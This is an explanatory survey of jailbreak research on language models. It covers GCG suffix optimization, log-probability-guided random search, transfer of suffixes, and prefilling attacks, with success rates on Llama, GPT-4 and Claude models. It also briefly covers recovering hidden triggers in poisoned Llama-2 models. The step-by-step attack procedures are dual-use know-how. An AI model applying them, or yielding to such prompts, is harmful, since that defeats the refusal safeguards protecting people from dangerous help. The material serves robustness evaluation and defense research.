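# Adaptive and human attacks that break robustness-trained language models

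## Robustness claims, jailbreaks and the lesson of image classifiers (to 2023)

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, some of which explains how to do harm. Developers therefore use refusal training, a stage of fine-tuning in which the model learns from examples and human ratings to answer ordinary questions and decline harmful ones. Users soon found jailbreaks, which are inputs or whole conversations that get a model to give harmful help it has learned to refuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes early jailbreaks in which the user told ChatGPT a cover story about researching harmful language.

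Researchers responded with extra training meant to keep a model refusing under attack, and a model trained this way is called robustness-trained. They reported attack success rates close to zero for several such training methods, including circuit breakers, a 2024 technique that trains a model to disrupt its internal states when it starts producing harmful content. Those rates cover only the attacks researchers tried. People working on image classifiers had argued for years, before chatbots became common, about how well such rates predict resistance to untried attacks.

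### The attacker's goal and the attack success rate

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, state the attacker's goal formally. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all token sequences. The model, LLM, maps one sequence to another. Given a harmful request $R$ and a judge that returns YES or NO, the attacker must

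$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \text{ subject to } \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}.$$

The prompt $P$ need not be short, readable or similar to $R$. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a jailbreak. Judges' mistakes have made some published results too high or too low.

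The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack produces a response the judge counts as harmful. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, attacked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chat model by appending strings of odd-looking tokens to 388 harmful requests. One short string worked on 47.4% of them. The rate was 86.6% when a request counted as a success if any of several strings worked.

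The definition of success matters just as much. In half of AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, the model must produce exact harmful strings, while in the other half any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful instruction counts as success. On the open chat model Vicuna-7B, their attack succeeded 88% of the time by the strict standard and 99% by the loose one. An attack success rate therefore depends on the model, the attack, the set of requests, the judge and the budget, and two rates are comparable only if these match.

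### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defense works is either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove. They also follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh randomness, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

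Threat models for image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker can change the picture. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that this makes little sense for a chatbot. No human inspects the prompt, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding the attack, and its length is limited only by how much text the model can take in. Threat models for language models differ mainly in how much access the attacker has to the model.

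| Access | What the attacker gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The text of the answer | Rewording by hand, prompts written with the help of another model, reuse of prompts that worked elsewhere |
| Token probabilities | The answer, plus the probabilities of candidate next tokens | Trial and error with a score: change the prompt and keep the change if a compliant opening became more probable |
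| Prefilling | The right to write the first words of the model's own answer | Starting the answer with a compliant opening, without any search |
| Full weights | Every parameter and internal state | Gradients with respect to the input; embedding attacks, which optimize the numerical vectors fed to the model instead of real tokens; retraining that removes the refusals |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, black-box access with output scores, and black-box access to generated text alone. These categories don't cover prefilling, which a vendor may offer or withhold separately. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, while Anthropic's returned only text for the Claude models but allowed prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill it too. Vendors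 also change these features. OpenAI changed how one interface parameter behaves, and two published attacks that depended on it stopped working.

Researchers disagree about whether a test should give the attacker full access to the model's weights. Jain and colleagues call robustness under such white-box access an aspirational goal for language models. They argue that commercial developers keep their parameters secret, and that someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away without needing a clever prompt. Carlini and colleagues argue in their 2019 guide that a defense that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. Both arguments are valid. A successful white-box attack on a model that customers reach only through a chat window shows that some input can still produce harmful answers, which robustness training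 is supposed to prevent, but it does not show that a customer could repeat the attack.

Researchers also disagree about how much computation to allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the number of times the attacker may run the model. They argue that attacks on text take so much computation that a defense has real value if it multiplies the amount needed. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and deny that a defense is secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. A robustness claim can reasonably depend on a limit on the attacker's computation, but it should state that limit.

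### How defenses for image classifiers failed

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny changes to the pixels, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier give the wrong label. The altered picture is an adversarial example: a picture $x'$ close to the original $x$ that the classifier labels incorrectly. Finding one is a routine calculation when the weights are available. The attacker picks a loss $L$ that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label $y$, computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, and repeats the step

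$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj pulls the picture back within the permitted distance of the original. This is projected gradient descent. Every step adjusts all the pixels at once by a small amount, and against an undefended classifier a single step is sometimes enough.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that the standard attack failed because distillation enlarged the values that enter the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. They scaled those values back down, made two other minor changes, and got the label they wanted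 on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

This failure is called gradient masking. The model appears robust because its gradients no longer guide the attack, but inputs that fool it still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) explains this geometrically. Each image sits inside a region where the classifier gives the right label. Real robustness moves the edge of that region further from the image, whereas masking leaves the edge in place and turns the gradient so that it no longer points there.

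The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also describes a way around the problem. The attacker queries the defended classifier for labels, trains a substitute model on them, finds adversarial examples on the substitute, and tries them on the target. In one test on an adversarially trained classifier (one trained on adversarial examples), a direct attack using the target's gradients succeeded on 10.12% of images. Examples found on the substitute, without access to those gradients, succeeded on 38.54%.

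*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common the problem was. The paper examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness under white-box access without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each defense had stated.

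The gradients failed for different reasons, so the attackers used different remedies. If a defense contained a step without a usable derivative, they ran the defense unchanged but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For defenses that randomly altered the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Averaging reduced one classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although its defenders had dismissed an attack over all their random choices as computationally impossible.

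The original evaluation of thermometer encoding, a defense that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, already contained evidence against it. Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but adversarial images made for another model reduced this to 67%. The stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues left 30% accuracy, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Only two of the nine defenses held up to their stated claims. Both were forms of adversarial training, and the better one kept only 47% accuracy under attack.

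From such cases the authors drew up a list of warning signs:

- Gradient-free attacks, which only query the model, beat attacks that use its gradients. The attacker with gradients has more information and should do at least as well.
- Unbounded attacks fail to reach 100%. An attacker free to change every pixel can turn any picture into plain gray, so a shortfall must come from the attack.
- Extra iterations bring no benefit, to the point that a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
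- Random sampling turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

The sign about iterations is easy to misapply because testers also double the number of steps to check whether an attack has converged. In that check, a flat success rate is the desired result, though the attack has possibly converged on a poor solution. If the rate still climbs, the published ASR was too low.

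Gomes measured several of these effects. A network trained against a one-step attack classified 88.5% of pictures correctly under that attack but only 71% of clean pictures, and a many-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A published defense called Adversarial Interpolation had 73.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Its accuracy was still 4% when the attack had no limit on distortion, although any classifier should fall to zero under those conditions. A stronger collection of attacks cut its accuracy from 73.5% to 39%. The checklist can raise suspicion about a defense, but a defense that shows none of the signs may not have been tested against an attack that breaks it.

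### Adaptive attacks and the burden of proof

By 2020 researchers were testing nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define these as attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense". They examined thirteen recent defenses from the main conferences and circumvented all of them, although most had come with an adaptive evaluation.

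The defenders had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without asking how their own defense differed. Others had optimized a loss function that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The successful attacks needed no new technique and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They allow that some of the underlying ideas might improve robustness somewhat, but showing this would take a strong adaptive test.

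Attackers and defenders face such different tasks because a strong claim of robustness requires the judge to return "no" for every prompt $P$ that the threat model allows. One "yes" refutes the claim, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, because they cover only the prompts they tried. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason. They also illustrate how little random testing can help. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find it quickly. A measured ASR is thus a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, assuming that the judge is right.

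An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it respects the threat model that the defenders stated. A single success disproves only the claim that no attack works. Disproving the weaker claim that a defense makes attacks succeed less often or require more resources takes a comparison with an undefended model. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist for some image classifiers, but they cover small changes to particular pictures and don't cover pictures outside the tested set.

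### From pixels to tokens

A failed attack is some evidence of robustness if the attack is known to be strong. In 2023 the attacks on text were weak, as Carlini and colleagues showed with an experiment designed to measure their strength. They first tried two existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA model with alignment training. Even when the attacker controlled thirty tokens, ARCA made the model produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%, which could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were poor.

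To test whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. They fed up to a million token sequences at a time into the older, smaller GPT-2 until they found prompts that made it emit a very improbable token. Then they ran the attacks to see if they could find any prompt with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks usually missed solutions that certainly existed, their failure against Vicuna was little evidence that it was robust.

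The same team then attacked open models that take images as well as text. They adjusted the pixels to make a harmful opening more probable, and this worked in every case within 500 steps. Text is harder to attack because tokens are discrete. A pixel can get slightly brighter, and the gradient shows whether that helps, but changing a token means replacing it with another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, so it may be badly wrong about a whole-token replacement. Trying every input is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of size $V$ gives $V^{20}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless conjectured that a better optimizer for text would break aligned models.

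It arrived the following month. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack by Zou and colleagues, leaves the harmful request as it is and searches for a suffix to put after it. It needs full weights. Its objective is a target string, a fixed compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If $x_{1:n}$ is the full input and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ the target string of $H$ tokens, the loss is

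$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

where $p$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each target token in turn. A low loss means that the model is likely to begin its answer with the target string.

The reasoning behind this objective is practical. An attacker who aimed for a complete harmful answer would have to fix its wording in advance, although many other wordings would serve, and would need a new one for every request. Aiming for only the first word is too little, because a suffix that changed the subject to something innocent could also make "Sure" likely. A target that repeats the request avoids this, and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on. The search then runs as follows:

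1. Place a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens after the request.
2. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token. This yields, for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
3. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Draw 512 candidate suffixes, each of which differs from the current one by a single swap taken at random from these lists.
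5. Run the model on all the candidates, compute their exact losses, and adopt the best.
6. Repeat 500 times.

The gradient only narrows the list of candidates, and exact losses determine the final choice. AutoPrompt, an older method, was nearly the same but chose one position before looking for a replacement. To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 harmful behaviors, introducing the behaviors one by one as the suffix began to work. On 100 other behaviors, the suffix succeeded 84% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with considerable safety training, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Against Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 98% of the time.

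Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the attackers had never seen. When the attackers could try several suffixes, the success rate was 46.9% for GPT-4 and 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, but 2.1% for Claude 2. Despite this apparent robustness, Zou and colleagues also obtained harmful output from Claude 2 by playing a simple word game with it before the attack. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to thirty seconds rewording each request that had failed, and nearly all of them then worked. These trials were informal, but they suggested that a person could succeed where the algorithm had failed.

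GCG had two weaknesses as a test for later work. First, its loss is a proxy for the judge's verdict, and the two can differ. A model may open with the target string and then refuse, or give harmful help after some other opening. Carlini and colleagues had seen a small instance of this when Vicuna produced the abusive phrase they wanted and immediately added that it was joking. Second, GCG needs a lot of compute. A standard run evaluates 256,000 candidates on each model, and Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks on images.

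### Language-model defenses in 2023

Jain and colleagues used GCG to test the three classic families of image defenses on language models: detecting the attack, cleaning the input, and adversarial training. Their detector was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and GCG suffixes are gibberish, so the filter caught practically all of them. The team then made the attack adaptive by adding perplexity to its loss:

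$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

This had limited success. With a fluency weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, the suffixes almost always passed the filter when it scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed when it scored the prompt in short windows. With a higher weight, they stopped working as jailbreaks. The filter also flagged roughly one in ten harmless prompts.

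For cleaning, the team had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it went to the target model. The ASR on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. An adaptive attack with full access defeated this defense by optimizing an input that made an open paraphrasing model repeat ten adversarial tokens exactly. Adversarial training failed even without an adaptive attack. Producing a single GCG string could take hours, too long to do at every training step, so the team mixed in harmful prompts written by people instead. The ASR under GCG stayed at 95% to 96%.

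Jain and colleagues found that filtering and paraphrasing worked better for language models than comparable defenses ever had for images. They left open whether this was because language models are easier to defend or because the available optimizers were weak. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes an adaptive attack that used random search instead of gradients and discarded every candidate that the perplexity filter would have caught. It got past a windowed filter guarding a safety-tuned Llama-2 model. That filter let through 99.9% of harmless prompts, which made it more lenient than the one in 2023. The result therefore shows that much of the difficulty of evading the filter had come from the optimizer, but not that the original settings would have failed.

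Few developers of defenses went even as far as Jain and colleagues had. Looking back in 2025, Nasr and colleagues describe two habits that took hold as the field moved from images to language models. Many teams tested new defenses with static attacks, which are fixed sets of prompts collected because they worked on older models. Others ran a generic optimizer such as GCG with a modest amount of compute and didn't adapt it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues judge this strictly worse than the practice in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. The 2019 guide had already warned that existing attacks with default settings prove little about a new defense, even for images, where the default attacks were strong.

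## Random search against safety-trained and adversarially trained models (early 2024)

In 2023, Jain and colleagues adversarially trained a model on a fixed set of prompts, and GCG still broke it almost every time. In February 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) in *HarmBench*. Their method runs GCG against the model throughout training, so the attack prompts change as the model does. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model is also called R2D2. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

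In April 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues published an attack that got harmful answers from R2D2 on all 50 requests in their test set. It uses no gradients. A person writes a prompt suited to the model, and a random search then adjusts a short suffix if the interface allows it.

HarmBench is a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, on which its developers compared 18 attacks and 33 models. They built it because earlier papers had tested attacks inconsistently. For example, the number of tokens a model may generate before its answer is judged could change the ASR by up to 30%, but it had not been standardized. HarmBench sets it at 512. To separate a model's compliance from its competence, the judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the answer contains mistakes.

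### The R2D2 training loop

GCG needs about 20 minutes on one A100 processor to produce a single attack prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 trains on eight attack prompts at each of 500 steps. Running GCG from scratch every time would take 4,000 searches, or more than 1,300 processor-hours. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this by keeping a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with a target string, and letting every search resume where it had stopped. One training step goes as follows:

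1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each of them against the model as it currently is.
3. Compute the losses below on the updated prompts, and add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations so that the model stays useful.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total.

Every 50 steps, the procedure resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. If $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the string $t$ after the prompt $x$, the two safety losses are

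$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

The first grows as the compliant target string becomes more likely, and the second shrinks as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The run took 16 hours on eight processors and somewhat reduced the model's general ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, while a standard instruction-tuned model built on the same base scored 6.5.

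Both losses concern only how the answer opens, and every attack prompt in the pool is a request followed by a suffix. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs that this limited R2D2's robustness. R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr, a comparable model without the extra training, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in ordinary prose, and they succeeded against R2D2 48% and 61% of the time. Averaged over all attacks, R2D2 was less robust than the two smaller Llama 2 chat models. The researchers suggested that training might have to include several kinds of attack, though they also wrote that adversarial training "can confer broad robustness".

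They also plotted GCG's loss and found that it stayed high on R2D2, meaning that the attack never made the target string likely. But R2D2 was trained specifically to keep that loss high, so we would expect a high value even if the model still answers harmful requests that take some other form.

### How the random search works

Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attack to each model but not to each request. Their standard prompt surrounds the request with a list of rules about how to answer, including how the answer should begin. They wrote these rules by hand and tuned them one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also wrote an in-context prompt, which shows the model an example of a harmful answer for it to imitate. Both prompts leave room for a suffix, which starts at 25 tokens and which the search fills in:

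1. Replace a few neighboring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
2. Run the model on the whole prompt and read off the log-probability of the target token, usually "Sure", as the first token of the answer.
3. Keep the change if this number went up, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat up to 10,000 times. If the attack still fails, start over, up to ten times in all.

Written as a formula, with $P(R, s)$ for the prompt that contains request $R$ and suffix $s$, the search replaces $s$ with $s'$ only if

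$$\log p\big(t \mid P(R, s')\big) > \log p\big(t \mid P(R, s)\big),$$

where $t$ is the target token. Here is an invented run with a suffix of four placeholder tokens:

| Suffix tried | Log-probability of the target token | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [A] [B] [C] [D] | −8.0 | 0.03% | Starting point |
| [A] [K] [M] [D] | −8.6 | 0.02% | Undo |
| [A] [B] [P] [Q] | −6.2 | 0.2% | Keep |
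| [R] [S] [P] [Q] | −3.0 | 5% | Keep |
| [R] [T] [U] [Q] | −1.0 | 37% | Keep |

The probability is $e$ raised to the log-probability, so a log-probability of $-8$ is a probability of about 0.0003, and $-1$ is about 0.37. By the end, a model sampling at these probabilities starts its answer with the target token more than one time in three. Someone who saw only the text would have noticed almost nothing until the last steps, because the model would have refused nearly every time. The search depends on an interface that returns log-probabilities because they show progress long before the answers change.

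Zou and colleagues had avoided one-word targets because the model might change the subject. The new attack's hand-written prompt addresses this by telling the model what to write after the first word, but the problem recurred with long suffixes. In a trial on Google's Gemma-7B, 60-token suffixes had the lowest ASR of all lengths tried, although they did not have the lowest target probability. The model often started with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request.

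The starting suffix also matters. The researchers first ran the search on an easy harmful request, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder ones, a method they call self-transfer. Most requests then took fewer than 200 iterations, and fewer than a tenth took 4,000, which takes about 21 minutes on one processor for Llama-3-8B. Each iteration runs the model once, so even a full search of 10,000 iterations takes much less compute than a standard GCG run with 256,000 candidates. It also needs less memory because it computes no gradients.

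### Which part of the attack broke which model

The test set contained 50 AdvBench requests that other researchers had chosen to be distinct from one another. The team required a score of 10 from GPT-4, but also read all the answers themselves and marked any model on which GPT-4 had made many mistakes. The Llama models ran with a safety prompt from Meta that makes them harder to jailbreak.

| Model and prompt | Prompt alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
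|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B and 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom prompt | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard prompt | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, in-context prompt | 90% | 100% | – |

On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the standard prompt alone never succeeded. Adding random search raised the attack success rate to about half, and starting the search from a better suffix raised it to 100% without any restarts. The best earlier attack on this model, which used a language model to rephrase requests persuasively, reached 92% with ten tries per request and 46% with one.

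For R2D2, by contrast, most of the gain came from changing the structure of the prompt. Random search and self-transfer together raised its ASR only from 8% to 12%. The in-context prompt raised it to 90% before any search, and random search then raised it to 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this prompt because R2D2 had been trained to refuse requests followed by a suffix, and the in-context prompt looks different. They also changed the target token from "Sure" to "Step" to fit the new format.

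R2D2 had probably learned to resist prompts of the kind it saw in training, and was not just giving GCG useless gradients. If gradient masking were the explanation, a search that ignores gradients should have succeeded where GCG failed, but random search mostly failed too, at 12%. GCG's 5.9% can therefore be accurate and still be weak evidence about other kinds of prompts. It is unclear how much R2D2's training protects against the in-context prompt, because the study did not try that prompt on Zephyr.

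One of the published sample answers points to a small flaw in this part of the test. The in-context prompt contains an example answer to a harmful request that is nearly the same as one of the 50 test requests. R2D2's answer to that test request began by copying the example's first three steps word for word, and the judge counted it as a jailbreak even though the attacker had supplied those steps. Since the requests are meant to be distinct, this probably affects only one of them, or two percentage points.

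No single prompt structure worked on every model. The in-context prompt that broke R2D2 had no success on Llama-2-Chat-7B without a search. The standard prompt jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo on every request. It failed completely on GPT-4o, and adding random search hardly helped, but a rewritten prompt raised the attack success rate to 72%. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only with the standard prompt and random search would have concluded that it was robust to this kind of attack.

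The same team also used random search to win a 2024 competition on finding hidden triggers. The organizers had poisoned five Llama-2-7B models so that a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens switched off the refusals in each. There were far too many possible strings to search blindly, but all five models came from the same base model, and the vectors of tokens in a trigger change unusually much during poisoning. By comparing these vectors across models, the team narrowed the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Random search over these short lists earned the best total score. As with R2D2, knowing how the models had been trained made a simple search effective.

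### Transfer and prefilling on Claude models

Anthropic's interface returned only text, so the team could not run the search on Claude models directly. Instead, they optimized a suffix on GPT-4 and sent it to Claude, repeating the prompt up to 100 times because Claude's answers vary. In a separate attack, they prefilled Claude's answer with a compliant opening.

| Model | Transfer, 1 try | Transfer, best of 100 | Opening alone, 1 try | Prompt and opening, 1 try | Prompt and opening, best of 10 |
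|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 90% | 100% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 68% | 98% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 100% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 96% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

The transfer results depended on where the attacker put the rules. On the first try, Claude 2.0 complied with 2% of requests when the whole prompt was in the user's message, and with 90% when the rules were in the system prompt, the field where a developer sets general instructions. The suffix from GPT-4 was unnecessary on Claude 2.0, where the hand-written prompt alone had a 92% success rate. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the success rate was 2% with the prompt alone and 70% with the suffix added.

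Claude 3 Opus shows most clearly how much a result can depend on the attacker's access. The transferred suffix failed on every request, even with 100 tries. But prefilling, which requires no optimization, succeeded on 76% of requests on the first try and on all of them within ten. For most Claude models, a user with ordinary access to the interface could have almost always succeeded with one fixed prompt and one prewritten opening to the response for each request.

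The result for Claude 2.1 is more doubtful. With 100 tries per request, prefilling reached a 100% success rate according to GPT-4, but Andriushchenko and colleagues marked the figure because they found multiple false positives. In the examples they published, Claude 2.1 began with the compliant opening and then wrote an empty outline with no harmful content. GPT-4 gave these answers the top score, and a simple judge that looks for refusal phrases also accepted them. The team did not publish a corrected rate.

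Many tries per request make such errors more serious. If a judge gives full marks to only 2% of worthless answers and the attacker stops at the first full mark, 100 tries would produce a false success on about 87% of requests. Later studies found systematic errors in judges, but in this study the judges agreed fairly well on most models. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, used as judges, both gave a 100% success rate for the strongest attack on each of ten models, including R2D2. The judge based on refusal phrases gave between 90% and 98%, and Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify unsafe text, gave between 86% and 98%. On R2D2, the refusal-phrase judge gave 98% and Llama Guard 2 gave 96%, so the attack's success on that model does not depend on the choice of judge.

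### Limits of the evidence

If the 50 requests were a random sample of similar ones, success on all of them would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 93%, but that difference hardly matters for a model that was supposed to resist. The kind of request matters more than the number. In a small check for HarmBench, a researcher spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and found half of them. The results therefore show that refusal training failed, but they are a poor measure of how much a criminal would gain. Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that an answer with full marks from GPT-4 is not always useful to an attacker.

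Some of their comparisons with earlier attacks are also uneven. For R2D2, they compare their 100% with the 61% that TAP achieved in HarmBench, but the HarmBench figure comes from different requests and a different judge. The same is true of the earlier figures for the larger Llama 2 models and GPT-4 Turbo, so these comparisons don't show exactly how much stronger the new attack is. The comparisons between prompts on R2D2 don't have this problem because they use the same requests and judge.

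The attack on hosted models also depended on what the vendor's interface allowed. OpenAI returned the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, but the team found it easy to write a prompt that brought "Sure" into that list. A bigger problem was that the log-probabilities varied even when the team sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with the same seed and random sampling turned off, so the search sometimes kept a change that had not helped. It still succeeded on 96% of requests.

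### Interfaces and models since 2024

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. In mid-2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to developers for tasks such as controlling the format of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support it, and Claude Fable 5 has returned an error for such requests since its release in June. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same restriction for the next version. The company has also retired the models in the table above, so outsiders can no longer repeat those tests, though researchers can still apply for access to Claude 3 Opus.

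OpenAI has narrowed access to token probabilities but had not removed it by early 2026, according to users on its developer forum. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error from GPT-5 models saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces this restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, a developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get token probabilities from those two models in January 2026 by turning reasoning off. Another user, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, successfully requested the top 20 token probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering.

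The 2024 attack is also harder to use on reasoning models because it assumes that the first token after the prompt is the first token of the answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so a suffix that makes "Sure" likely at the start of the output does not control the answer that follows.

None of these restrictions applies to open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 such models with 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 179 clearly harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer as strongly harmful. When the attacker could try every kind of opening, the ASR was close to 100% for nearly all the large recent models. With the same number of attempts but no prefilling, the ASR varied widely among these models and was already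 83% for DeepSeek-R1.

A plain compliant opening no longer works well. In the same study, a generic "Sure" succeeded on average 19.6% of the time across six recent models, and one that named the topic succeeded 47.1% of the time. The best type of opening averaged 73.7%. Some reasoning models were more resistant. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B complied with 25% of requests when the attacker prefilled its reasoning, but with at least 99% when the attacker left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer. This usually made the model less capable, lowering its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 points. As in 2024, an attack adapted to the model worked much better than a generic one. An opening written for GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered the mathematics score by only about five points.

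Some models may also detect that they did not write the opening. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Opus 4.5, when prompted to check, identified between 9% and 35% of prefilled answers that went against its preferences, and never flagged its own answers as prefilled. The test covered preferences rather than harmful requests, so it is only weak evidence of how the model would respond to a jailbreak.

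There is less evidence about random search on models from 2025 and 2026, and the closest results come from other adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues later tested a search guided by a language model, which succeeded more than 80% of the time on most combinations of model and defense, with GPT-5 Mini as an exception. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a tree search that learns from the model's replies was the strongest of four automated attacks. It succeeded in 5.0% to 8.8% of attempts on three Claude models, while fixed templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These rates are far below those Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2024, but the two studies count successes differently. The 2026 study reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and at least four of its five judges had to agree on each success. The 2024 study counted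 a request as broken if any of up to 100 tries succeeded.

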